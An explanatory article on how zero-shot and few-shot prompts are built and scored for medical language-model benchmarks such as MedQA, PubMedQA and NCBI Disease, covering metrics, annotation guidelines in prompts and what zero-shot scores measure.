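# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting for medical tasks: what each tests and how the prompts are built

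## Medical test sets and the two kinds of prompt

Zero-shot and few-shot prompting are two ways of setting a task for a language model. A zero-shot prompt states the task and gives the item to solve. A few-shot prompt also includes a small number of solved examples, called demonstrations. In medicine, researchers use both to test models on answering licensing-exam questions, finding drug names in research papers, sorting abstracts by topic and writing summaries. The same model can score quite differently under the two, so a score such as "80 per cent on medical exam questions" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of prompt produced it.

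### What a model does with a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text at the start of the sequence. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes the process as generating text conditional on a prefix.

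The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. Training repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in some existing text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. About three fifths of the text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from other web pages, books and the English Wikipedia.

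A language model learns in training to continue text in likely ways, and it learns a good deal of medicine in the process. For example, after "Insulin is a hormone made in the", the likely next word is "pancreas". The model's weights don't contain a library that anyone could search. Information that the model can produce from them, when the prompt doesn't supply it, is usually called internal knowledge.

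Further training can change the weights again. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of a task. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, write its aim as finding the weights θ that maximise

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ ; θ)

where each xᵢ is an input from the training data and yᵢ its correct response. In words: adjust the weights until the right answers to the training examples are as probable as possible.

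Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many kinds of requests, each paired with a good response. After it, a model tends to carry out a request instead of continuing it like a page of prose. A model without it may well follow an exam question with another exam question. *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes three optional stages for turning a general model into a medical one: more training on plain medical text, then instruction tuning on questions with answers, then training on human preferences, where each item pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. Most models that people now use through a chat window have had instruction tuning. GPT-3 had not in 2020, which matters when interpreting its zero-shot scores.

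### Where the terms come from

Before GPT-3, the standard way to make a language model do a task was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues tested how well a large model could do tasks without changes to its weights. In their few-shot setting, the prompt held as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The one-shot setting allowed one demonstration, and they treated it separately because people are often given a task as an instruction and one example. The zero-shot setting allowed only an instruction.

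Medical researchers kept the words and shrank the numbers: Chen and colleagues, for instance, tested prompts with one and with five fixed demonstrations.

Few-shot prompting, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights θ unchanged. Let d be the wording of the task and x the item to solve. With a zero-shot prompt, the model's probability for an answer y is p(y | d, x ; θ). A two-shot prompt adds two demonstrations, each an item with its answer, so the probability becomes p(y | d, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x ; θ). Brown and colleagues called the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning. They deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the demonstrations or only recognises a kind of task from its training.

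They also warned that the older term "zero-shot transfer" could mislead, because some earlier writers had used it for any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, even when the prompt contained solved examples.

How much the demonstrations helped GPT-3 depended heavily on the task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the scores were 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the model's training data. They called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres would also have to guess which columns to include.

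### One item, written both ways

Here is an invented pharmacology question as a zero-shot prompt:

```
Choose the correct option. Reply with one letter.

Which vitamin reverses the effect of warfarin?
(A) Vitamin B12  (B) Vitamin C  (C) Vitamin D  (D) Vitamin K
Answer:
```

And as a two-shot prompt:

```
Choose the correct option. Reply with one letter.

Which drug reverses an opioid overdose?
(A) Atropine  (B) Naloxone  (C) Protamine  (D) Heparin
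Answer: B

Which drug is the standard antidote to paracetamol poisoning?
(A) Acetylcysteine  (B) Digoxin  (C) Insulin  (D) Warfarin
Answer: A

Which vitamin reverses the effect of warfarin?
(A) Vitamin B12  (B) Vitamin C  (C) Vitamin D  (D) Vitamin K
Answer:
```

The first line is the task definition. The two solved questions are the demonstrations, the warfarin question is the test item, and the final "Answer:" is the answer slot, where the model's own text begins. The correct answer is D in both versions. Neither demonstration mentions vitamin K, so in both versions the model has to get that fact from its weights. The demonstrations show the answer format, a single capital letter after the slot, and give some indication of the subject and level of the questions.

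This layout follows Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, who ended every prompt with the same answer slot. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable as its answer, without letting it write anything. This method is known as option-probability scoring. The alternative, letting the model write and then searching the text for its choice, is more error-prone than it sounds. In *Medmarks*, a comparison of 61 models on medical tasks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that their grader marked right answers wrong because of their format, so they rewrote it to accept the letter, the text of the option, or both. The problem was worst with small models, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where the prompt called for a short answer.

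Whoever writes a few-shot prompt must also decide whether to use the same demonstrations for every test item or choose them separately for each, and whether to include written reasoning (a chain of thought) before the answer in each demonstration.

### The test sets

Most published comparisons of the two kinds of prompt in medicine use the same dozen or so public test sets.

The best-known test set is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues collected it from medical board exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). In English-language papers, "MedQA" usually refers to the US part. Many of its questions describe a patient at length and then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. In one, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination, white cells in the urine and a negative culture; the answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. To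 comply with fair-use law, the team randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, use a five-option version. Random guessing would score about 25% with four options and 20% with five, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects more than 193,000 questions in 21 subjects from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. The questions average about 13 tokens, compared with 117 for the US exam questions, which leaves less room for a case to work through.

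The third exam set is part of MMLU, a general test by Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work in using six of these subjects: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine. MMLU's makers, unusually, designed it only for zero-shot and few-shot testing, to measure what a model had learned in training.

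These exams were still hard for AI systems in 2020, when the best one that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% on the US questions with 18 textbooks to search. Warner and colleagues report mean scores of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA across a set of models that includes some very small ones. They describe the older collections of medical questions as mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models have largely mastered them.

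PubMedQA is different because the prompt includes the evidence. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research papers whose titles are questions and provides each abstract without its conclusion. One question is whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The abstract reports a rate of 16% with statins and 33% without, and the answer is yes. Some researchers also remove the rest of the abstract, as in *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on systems that look up medical literature. The question then tests whether a system can find the evidence itself.

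In the next group of tasks, the model has to extract or label information in a text. For BC5CDR, experts marked the chemicals and diseases in 1,500 PubMed articles. *Sieve-based coreference resolution enhances semi-supervised learning model for chemical-induced disease relation extraction* reports 5,385 mentions of chemicals and 4,424 of diseases in the test set, which is a third of the articles. NCBI Disease covers only diseases, in 793 abstracts. Two people marked each abstract, and *DNorm*, a paper on a system for disease names, gives their agreement as 87.5%, so the official answers contain some judgement calls. In ChemProt, a chemical and a protein are already marked in the text, and the model has to label the relation between them with one of five codes or "false". The code names don't describe the relations; CPR:9, for example, covers substrates.

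HoC and LitCovid are test sets for labelling whole documents, each of which can have several labels. The HoC labels are the ten "hallmarks of cancer", such as resisting cell death. *Is metadata of articles about COVID-19 enough for multilabel topic classification task?* lists the seven LitCovid topics as treatment, mechanism, prevention, case report, diagnosis, transmission and epidemic forecasting.

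Four of these sets (NCBI Disease, BC5CDR, HoC and ChemProt) date from 2014 to 2017, according to the references in *LinkBERT* (2022), a paper on an earlier biomedical language model. Their makers designed them for systems that would train on thousands of labelled items and learn the annotators' habits from them. Chen and colleagues argue that such sets are therefore unfair to a model that gets only a prompt. The objection seems right, but the score still matters to someone who needs names marked exactly as the annotators marked them.

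For summarization, the PubMed set pairs full articles with their abstracts, and MS^2 pairs groups of studies with the abstract of a review that cites them.

The table gives each task's form and the number of items that researchers usually score. The count for medical MMLU is from *SEMA-RAG*, and the counts for ChemProt and the tasks below it are from Chen and colleagues.

| Test set | The model receives | It must return | Items scored |
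|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | patient case or question, four options | one option | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | short question, four options | one option | 4,183 |
| Medical MMLU | question, four options | one option | 1,089 |
| PubMedQA | question and abstract without its conclusion | yes, no or maybe | 500 |
| BC5CDR | text of an article's title and abstract | chemical and disease names | 500 articles |
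| NCBI Disease | text of an abstract | disease names | 100 abstracts |
| ChemProt | text with a marked chemical and protein | relation code or "false" | 16,943 |
| HoC | cancer abstract | any of ten labels | 315 |
| LitCovid | details of a Covid-19 article | any of seven labels | 2,500 |
| PubMed summarization | full article | abstract | 6,658 |
| MS^2 | several studies | review abstract | 2,021 |

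### Splits and scores

The makers of a test set normally divide it into three parts: a training part for learning, a development part for trying out settings, and a test part for the final score. Fine-tuning may use the whole training part to change the model's weights. A few-shot prompt usually takes only a handful of demonstrations from it, and a zero-shot prompt uses none of it. MMLU has essentially no training part, but it provides five development questions per subject to serve as demonstrations.

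The training, development and test parts of a benchmark have to stay separate. Nori and colleagues point out that a prompt with the benchmark's own questions as examples would do better on those questions than on new ones. Tuning a prompt's wording by watching the test score has the same effect, though less obviously, so they held out a fifth of each set until the end. Reworded copies of test questions in the training part are another risk, because a method that picks similar questions as demonstrations can put the answer in the prompt. Indian entrance exams repeat questions, so Pal and colleagues split MedMCQA by exam and kept any question that closely matched another out of the development and test parts. MedQA was split at random after duplicates were removed, which gives weaker protection.

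Accuracy, the measure for the question sets, is the share of questions answered correctly, and it needs to be compared with a baseline. In PubMedQA, 55.2% of the labelled answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score about that. A single human annotator working without the conclusions scored 78.0%. A model that scores 60% is therefore only about five percentage points better than the program.

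Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds disease names in text, because most words in an abstract are not disease names and a program that returned nothing would be right about nearly all of them. The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of returned mentions that are right) and recall (the fraction of true mentions that the model finds). If an abstract has 10 true disease mentions and the model returns 8, of which 6 are right, precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is about 0.67.

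- Precision is the share of returned mentions that are right: 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of true mentions that the model found: 6/10 = 0.60.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90/1.35 = 0.67.

F1 lies closer to the lower of the two fractions when they are far apart, so a model gains little by returning every noun or only the one name most certain to be right. For BC5CDR and NCBI Disease, Chen and colleagues count a mention as right only if its boundaries match exactly. If one of the two wrong answers above were "diabetes" where the annotators marked "type 2 diabetes", it would count against the model twice, as a wrong answer and as a missed mention. A more lenient scorer would accept it, bringing the number of right answers to 7 and raising F1 to 0.78.

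For tasks with several labels, macro F1 computes F1 for each label and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For example, F1 scores of 0.90 on a frequent topic and 0.30 on a rare one give a macro F1 of 0.60. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all labels before computing F1, so frequent labels affect the score most. Chen and colleagues use macro F1 as the main measure for ChemProt, HoC and LitCovid.

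Summaries have no single right answer. The common automatic measure, ROUGE-L, scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference text, allowing gaps. On the PubMed set, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt scored 0.24, against 0.43 for BART, an older model fine-tuned for the task. Two resident physicians then rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. They rated GPT-4 higher than BART on readability (4.73 to 4.05), about the same on accuracy (4.83 to 4.76) and lower on completeness (3.57 to 4.02). GPT-4's summaries did leave more out, but much of the gap in ROUGE-L probably reflects wording, since BART had been trained on more than 100,000 PubMed abstracts and GPT-4 was given only an instruction.

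## How a zero-shot prompt defines a medical task

With a zero-shot prompt, everything the model needs to know about the task must be in the task definition or the model's weights. The definition can be very short for an exam question, because the question comes with a list of options and one of them is correct. Extraction and labelling usually need a longer definition, because annotators follow rules about what counts as a disease name or a current prescription, and those rules differ between test sets.

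### The parts of a task definition

Here is an invented task definition, followed by the item to label:

```
You are a hospital pharmacist reviewing clinical notes.
Decide whether the patient is taking the drug named below.
Labels: active, discontinued, neither.
Active: the patient takes the drug now, or the note starts it.
Discontinued: the patient used to take the drug, or the note stops it.
Neither: anything else, including a drug listed only as an allergy.
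If the note gives two instructions for one drug, follow the later one.
Reply with one label and nothing else.
```

Drug: penicillin
Note: Allergic to penicillin. Start doxycycline today, stop cefalexin.
Label:
```

The first line gives the model a role, and the second gives the instruction. The rest of the prompt contains the labels, their meanings, a tie-breaking rule for notes that fit more than one label, and the output format. The right answer is "neither". Someone who saw only the three label names could reasonably pick "discontinued", because nobody should be giving this patient penicillin. Knowing more pharmacology wouldn't settle the choice, because the people who designed the task decided which label applies.

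Of these parts, the role carries the least information about the task. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues (2024) tried openings such as "Act as a clinical NLP expert" (natural language processing). They report that such openings can improve the answers but published no scores for them.

Rules for doubtful cases matter more, especially with patient records, which often lack the information in question. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a study of breast cancer records, uses the label "Unknown" for information that is absent or inconclusive. Its prompts also include the date limits that applied to the annotation. Without them, a model could read the record correctly and still give an answer that differs from the official one.

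The prompt specifies an output format so that a program can read the answers. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), the prompt for Meta's LLaMA 3.1 contained extraction guidelines, the report, and a template in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The program recorded an answer as "missing" if the model's output was not valid JSON, and as "invalid" if the value was impossible, such as a 5 on the Fazekas scale of white-matter damage, which only goes up to 3.

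A format instruction only works on a model that follows instructions. He, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested BioMedLM, a model trained on biomedical papers without instruction tuning, on *MEDEVAL*, a set of tasks built on radiology reports. With zero-shot prompts, the model gave a usable answer for 40% of single sentences and about 1% of whole reports. When asked to label a sentence about sternotomy wires as normal or abnormal, it repeated the sentence. With demonstrations in the prompt, it gave usable answers for 92% of single sentences and 85% of whole reports.

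### Three real prompts, from sparse to full

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's o1-preview model on medical exams, uses the sparsest of the three prompts compared here. The prompt has one line above the question, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about medical knowledge," and "Answer:" with an opening bracket after the options. The line describes a page of solved questions more than it gives an instruction, and a model that continues such a page will put a letter after the bracket. The study used the same template for five-shot prompts, which do include questions with answers.

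The same study also has a tailored exam prompt of about 90 words. The third prompt is a template by He and colleagues for finding ambiguous sentences in radiology reports.

| Part | One-line header | Tailored exam prompt | MedEval, ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | none | none | none |
| Instruction | implied | select the most accurate answer | decide whether the sentence is ambiguous |
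| Label set | the question's options | the question's options | "ambiguous" or "unambiguous" |
| Meaning of labels | the text of each option | the text of each option | three causes of ambiguity |
| Output format | an opening bracket | the letter only | the label only |
| Tie-breaking | none | best option, one choice | none |

Almost none of the extra wording in the tailored prompt gives information about which option is right. The prompt names some subjects (anatomy, physiology, pathology, pharmacology and patient management), tells the model to think deeply, and sets the format. It had a marginally positive effect with o1-preview, about what one would expect when each question already defines its own task.

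MedEval's template is different because it defines a label. Under He and colleagues' definition, a sentence is ambiguous if it contains medical jargon with a different everyday meaning (such as "unremarkable"), contradictory findings, or a misleading grammatical error (such as a missing full stop between two sentences).

To a radiologist, "lungs are unremarkable" clearly means the lungs are normal. MedEval labels it ambiguous because the task was motivated by concern that patients misunderstand their reports. A model that knows radiology thoroughly could still give the wrong label, because this convention, which the prompt states in one clause, is specific to the test set.

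The definition seems to have only partly conveyed the convention. In zero-shot tests on chest sentences, a later, instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 judged ambiguity correctly 87.4% of the time, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) did so 65.8% of the time. On sentences about other parts of the body, they scored 64.5% and 52.1%. Both models did better at deciding whether those other sentences reported an abnormal finding (82.4% and 88.8%), a task whose prompt gave no definition. Models fine-tuned on MedEval's training data reached at least 97% on ambiguity in both groups, so the labels were consistent enough to learn. He and colleagues did not test the prompt without its definition, so it is unclear how much the definition added.

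Adding two demonstrations lowered GPT-3's score on the chest sentences to 83.2% and ChatGPT's to 58.3%, although demonstrations raised both models' scores on abnormality. The first demonstration in the two-shot prompt that He and colleagues print is "lungs are unremarkable". The definition had already quoted "unremarkable", so this example could add little, but that doesn't explain why the scores fell.

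### Six wordings against two examples

Sivarajkumar and colleagues compared wording with demonstrations more broadly, testing six kinds of zero-shot prompt and a two-shot prompt on five tasks. They used GPT-3.5, Gemini (through Google's chat application, previously Bard) and LLaMA-2. Newer models have long outperformed all three, so the scores are out of date.

The first task was to expand abbreviations such as "CR", which can mean cardiac resuscitation or computed radiography. The others were to find the interventions in research abstracts, work out what a word such as "this" refers to in a clinical note, decide whether a patient is currently taking a drug, and extract details such as dose and frequency.

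A prefix prompt puts a plain instruction before the text, and a cloze prompt leaves a blank for the model to fill. An anticipatory prompt puts preliminary questions before the task. A heuristic prompt lists rules to apply, and a chain-of-thought prompt instructs the model to reason before answering. The ensemble takes a majority vote over the answers from the other five prompts. All scores are accuracies.

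| Task and model | Two-shot | Heuristic | Prefix | Cloze | Anticipatory | Chain of thought | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations, GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Abbreviations, Gemini | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Abbreviations, LLaMA-2 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Interventions, GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
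| Interventions, Gemini | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Interventions, LLaMA-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Reference of words, GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Reference of words, Gemini | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Reference of words, LLaMA-2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Drug status, GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
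| Drug status, Gemini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Drug status, LLaMA-2 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Drug details, GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Drug details, Gemini | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Drug details, LLaMA-2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The paper's scores don't support its claim that few-shot prompting "consistently improved" accuracy except on abbreviations and drug details. Of the 15 pairs of model and task, the two-shot prompt scored higher than every zero-shot prompt in one (GPT-3.5 on interventions), tied with the best in two, and scored lower than at least one in the other 12. Even compared with the cloze prompt, often the weakest wording, it scored higher in seven pairs and lower in seven.

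The rule-based heuristic prompt scored higher than the prompt with two examples in 10 of the 15 comparisons. On abbreviations, it scored higher with all three models, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 with rules and 0.82 with examples. On identifying what words refer to, GPT-3.5 scored 0.94 with rules and 0.74 with examples, but Gemini did slightly worse with rules. On drug status, LLaMA-2 gained the most from rules, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.42 with examples.

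The prompts complicate this result. One rule for the abbreviation task is roughly that if the text is about the heart, "avr" probably stands for "aortic valve replacement". Such a rule contains both the answer and the cue for using it, so the high score doesn't show that general instructions can replace examples. Each chain-of-thought prompt includes a worked example with its answer, which makes it a one-shot prompt by the usual definition. In one, the note reads "Zosyn. This was stopped today", and the answer is that "this" refers to Zosyn, a drug, because it is the nearest noun before the pronoun. Even without the chain-of-thought and ensemble columns, though, the two-shot prompt still wins one pair, ties two and loses 12.

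The test samples were also small. The abbreviation task used 55 notes, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.82 is about eight notes. Sivarajkumar and colleagues also published only one two-shot score for each pair. Adding the same two examples to each wording would have been a cleaner test. The study does show that a weak zero-shot wording can make examples look useful when a better wording would have worked as well.

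### Annotation guidelines in the prompt

The rules a zero-shot prompt needs are often already in the guidelines that the test set's annotators used. These guidelines run from a few pages to dozens and include definitions, exceptions and examples. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, 2026) attributes many of the models' failures on hospital discharge notes to a mismatch with the annotators' conventions, particularly where a note only implies that someone should act. Dalmia adds that when labels come without reasons, nobody can tell such a mismatch from a mistake in clinical reasoning.

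*Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (Zhao and Goto, 2025) gives an example from BioRED, a set of PubMed abstracts with marked relations between drugs, genes and diseases. One abstract describes how the drug mexiletine controlled a dangerous heart rhythm. GPT-4 labelled the relation "positive correlation", presumably because the drug helped. That reading of the medicine is correct, but the guidelines' convention is to use "negative correlation" when a drug treats a disease.

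*Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of adding annotation guidelines to prompts for clinical text. The models had to mark problems, treatments and tests in synthetic discharge summaries, and were also tested on reports of adverse events after vaccination. The researchers started with a plain prompt, added definitions and rules from the annotation guidelines, and then added warnings about errors the models had made on training data. Under a lenient F1, which accepts an answer that overlaps the annotated text and has the right type, GPT-4 went from 0.804 to 0.827 and then 0.838 on the summaries, and from 0.583 to 0.660 and then 0.686 on the vaccine reports. GPT-3.5 started lower and gained more, ending at 0.719 on the summaries and 0.431 on the vaccine reports.

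Adding five demonstrations to the written rules raised GPT-4's scores to 0.861 and 0.736. The rules improved GPT-4's scores more than the demonstrations did, though the demonstrations might have helped more if they had been added first. BioClinicalBERT, an older fine-tuned model, still did better, with 0.901 and 0.802. GPT-4 also had difficulty identifying exact boundaries. With all the written rules and no demonstrations, its strict F1 on the summaries was only 0.526.

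Most of the 2025 and 2026 measurements come from PubMed abstracts, and the results conflict on whether including the complete guidelines in the prompt helps. Zhao and Goto found negligible gains when they gave GPT-4o the complete guidelines for NCBI Disease and BioRED. Suspecting that the length was the problem, they split the guidelines into passages and put only the relevant ones into each prompt. On NCBI Disease, this raised F1 from 0.757 to 0.810 when the model reasoned first and formatted its answer afterwards. On BC5CDR, F1 rose from 0.850 to 0.902 for chemicals and from 0.684 to 0.760 for diseases.

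Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, did see a gain from whole guidelines with the same model, GPT-4o. They used the finer labels of NCBI Disease, which separate specific diseases, classes of disease, composite mentions, and disease names that modify another noun. A plain prompt that only named these categories gave a strict F1 of 0.36. The same output scored 0.57 when the category was ignored, and 0.74 when any overlap also counted as a match. GPT-4o was therefore finding most of the diseases but often getting their categories or boundaries wrong. Adding the guidelines to the prompt raised the strict F1 to 0.46.

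The team then had GPT-4o revise the guidelines after comparing its own output with the official labels on a small sample, which raised the score to 0.50. A human expert's revision raised it to 0.58. The paper's text attributes the whole rise from 0.36 to 0.58 to the guidelines, but the original guidelines account for less than half of it.

Newer models make better use of annotation guidelines. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested a minimal prompt alone, with the original guidelines, and with refined guidelines, on about 100 abstracts from each test set. Each cell below gives the three strict F1 scores in that order.

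| Test set | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46, 0.73, 0.76 | 0.40, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.31, 0.55, 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.77 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.65 |
| BioRED | 0.74, 0.76, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.67, 0.69 | 0.45, 0.53, 0.54 |

The original guidelines helped every model on every dataset, and by far the most on NCBI Disease, probably because its categories need more explanation. BC5CDR needs only "chemical" and "disease", which any of these models can apply without much explanation. NCBI Disease separates specific diseases from disease classes, and the boundary between them depends on how its annotators chose to define it.

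To refine the guidelines, the model labelled 10 abstracts from the training set, and a program compared its labels with the official ones to find the most frequent type of error. The model then explained the pattern, turned it into an if-then rule with an exception, and added it to the guidelines. The cycle repeated until F1 reached 0.9 or stopped rising. On NCBI Disease, GPT-5 had missed "microcephaly", "mental retardation" and "short stature" in a list of a family's features. A new rule about such lists fixed that, but it also led the model to mark "copper accumulation" in a description of Wilson's disease, which the annotators had left unmarked. The net gains were small, and for DeepSeek they could have been due to chance.

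Long guidelines can also worsen a small model's performance. In a pilot test by the same team, Llama3-8B scored 0.10 with the minimal prompt and 0.07 with the guidelines.

### Where "zero-shot" ends

Hu and colleagues describe their prompts with guidelines and warnings as zero-shot, which fits the usual definition because the prompts contain no solved examples. But people can put information from labelled data into a prompt without including them.

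MedEval's definition of "ambiguous" includes only a fragment of a labelled example. It quotes one word, "unremarkable", which reveals the label of any sentence whose label depends on that word. "Zero-shot" still seems a fair description, because the designers invented the label and could have written the definition without looking at any labelled sentences.

Calling a prompt zero-shot is misleading if it lists the disease names that appear most often in the labelled data. In NCBI Disease, common mentions include "tumor" (43 times), "DM" (39) and "APC" (29), and Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o tended to miss the most common ones. "APC" is better known as a gene, and "DM" here can stand for myotonic dystrophy. Listing these strings as diseases would probably raise the score, but someone would first have to count them in the labelled data. Each entry gives the model an input and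 the annotators' answer, leaving out only the surrounding sentence.

Warnings are harder to judge. For example, Hu and colleagues wrote the rule "Consultation procedures should not be annotated as tests" after checking the models' output against a training set with 807 marked entities. The rule quotes no item from the data, and a careful annotator might have written it in advance. But it is a generalisation from those labels, and the team used more labelled data to write it than a five-shot prompt would contain.

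Guidelines can contain demonstrations, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs. Those for NCBI Disease include the sentence "Diastrophic dysplasia is an autosomal recessive disease" and label the first two words as a specific disease and the last three as a disease class. Kim and colleagues call their minimal prompt "zero-shot", which is the safer usage. Their refined guidelines add rules fitted to the errors on 10 labelled abstracts.

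Sometimes the finished prompt doesn't show that example data was used to write it. The brain MRI study adjusted its prompt on 30 reports before the full run. Zhao and Goto automated the process for LitCovid. A program compared the model's labels with the correct ones in batches of 100, and the model rewrote the instructions to reduce the differences. F1 rose from 0.798 to 0.822, with three demonstrations in the prompt in both cases. How often the annotators used each label influenced the new instructions, even where the instructions didn't mention frequencies.

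Some prompt tuning doesn't need labels. *PVminerLLM* (2026), which extracts what patients express in their messages, rewrote a zero-shot prompt to address several kinds of error. One was output that a program couldn't parse, which anyone can spot without knowing the right answers. Another was confusion between closely related labels, which can be found only by checking the output against correct labels. The rewritten prompt reduced common errors but was still not reliable enough on its own.

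## What a zero-shot score measures

Researchers often treat a zero-shot score on exam questions as a measure of how much medicine a model knows. Warner and colleagues, for instance, call accuracy on MedQA "a clear measure of the model's medical knowledge and clinical reasoning capabilities". The argument is that, with no solved examples or reference text in the prompt, a correct answer has to come from the model's weights.

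A correct zero-shot answer usually means the model has the relevant knowledge, though it can also come from a lucky guess or a hint in the options. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because a model can lose the point on a question it could have answered.

### What a correct answer requires

To get the point, a model has to grasp what the task is, know the answer, and give it in a form the scorer accepts. Leaving guesses aside, the score is a product:

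score = g × k × f

Here g is the share of items on which the model attempts the intended task, k is the share of those items that it answers correctly, and f is the share of those correct answers that the scorer can parse.

Suppose a model understands every question and knows 80% of the answers, but gives 10% of those in a form the scorer can't parse, such as a diagnosis without its option letter. It scores 1 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. Fixing the format problem with a clearer instruction, a demonstration or a scorer that accepts more formats will raise the score to 80% without adding to the model's medical knowledge.

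A model could score 72% by getting 72% of the answers right and formatting them all correctly, or by getting 90% right but giving a fifth of those in an unreadable format. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the replies or ask the same questions in another way.

Guessing raises the score. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 if every reply is readable. A score of 47.6% would then mean that the model knows about 30% of the answers. This correction is rough because a model that doesn't know the answer may still be able to rule out two options, which makes its guess better than a blind one.

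The factor that matters most depends on the task. An exam question with its answer options makes the task almost completely clear, so g should be close to 1 for any instruction-tuned model. It can be much lower when annotators followed their own conventions, as in NCBI Disease.

### Replies the scorer couldn't use

Chen and colleagues checked model output by hand on several test sets. They separated replies that addressed the task in the wrong format from replies that didn't address it at all, which they called hallucinated. LLaMA 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, had the worst results. With a zero-shot prompt on the 315 cancer abstracts of HoC, it gave 102 off-task replies and 69 misformatted ones, together more than half of its replies. One off-task reply was a request for the user to provide the list of relevant topics, which the model was supposed to produce.

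Adding one demonstration to the prompt reduced off-task replies from 102 to 0 and misformatted replies from 69 to 23. Macro F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The weights were the same, so the zero-shot score had understated what the model could do.

But most answers can still be wrong after the formatting is fixed. On ChemProt, LLaMA 2 gave 2,376 misformatted replies (14%) and 506 off-task ones (3%) with a zero-shot prompt. Adding one demonstration removed most of them, but macro F1 fell from 0.14 to 0.07. On MedQA, about a third of the zero-shot replies were misformatted. Some named a diagnosis without a letter, and a few off-task replies congratulated the user on choosing the correct option. A demonstration again fixed most of this, but accuracy rose only from 25% to 29% on a five-option test where guessing gives 20%.

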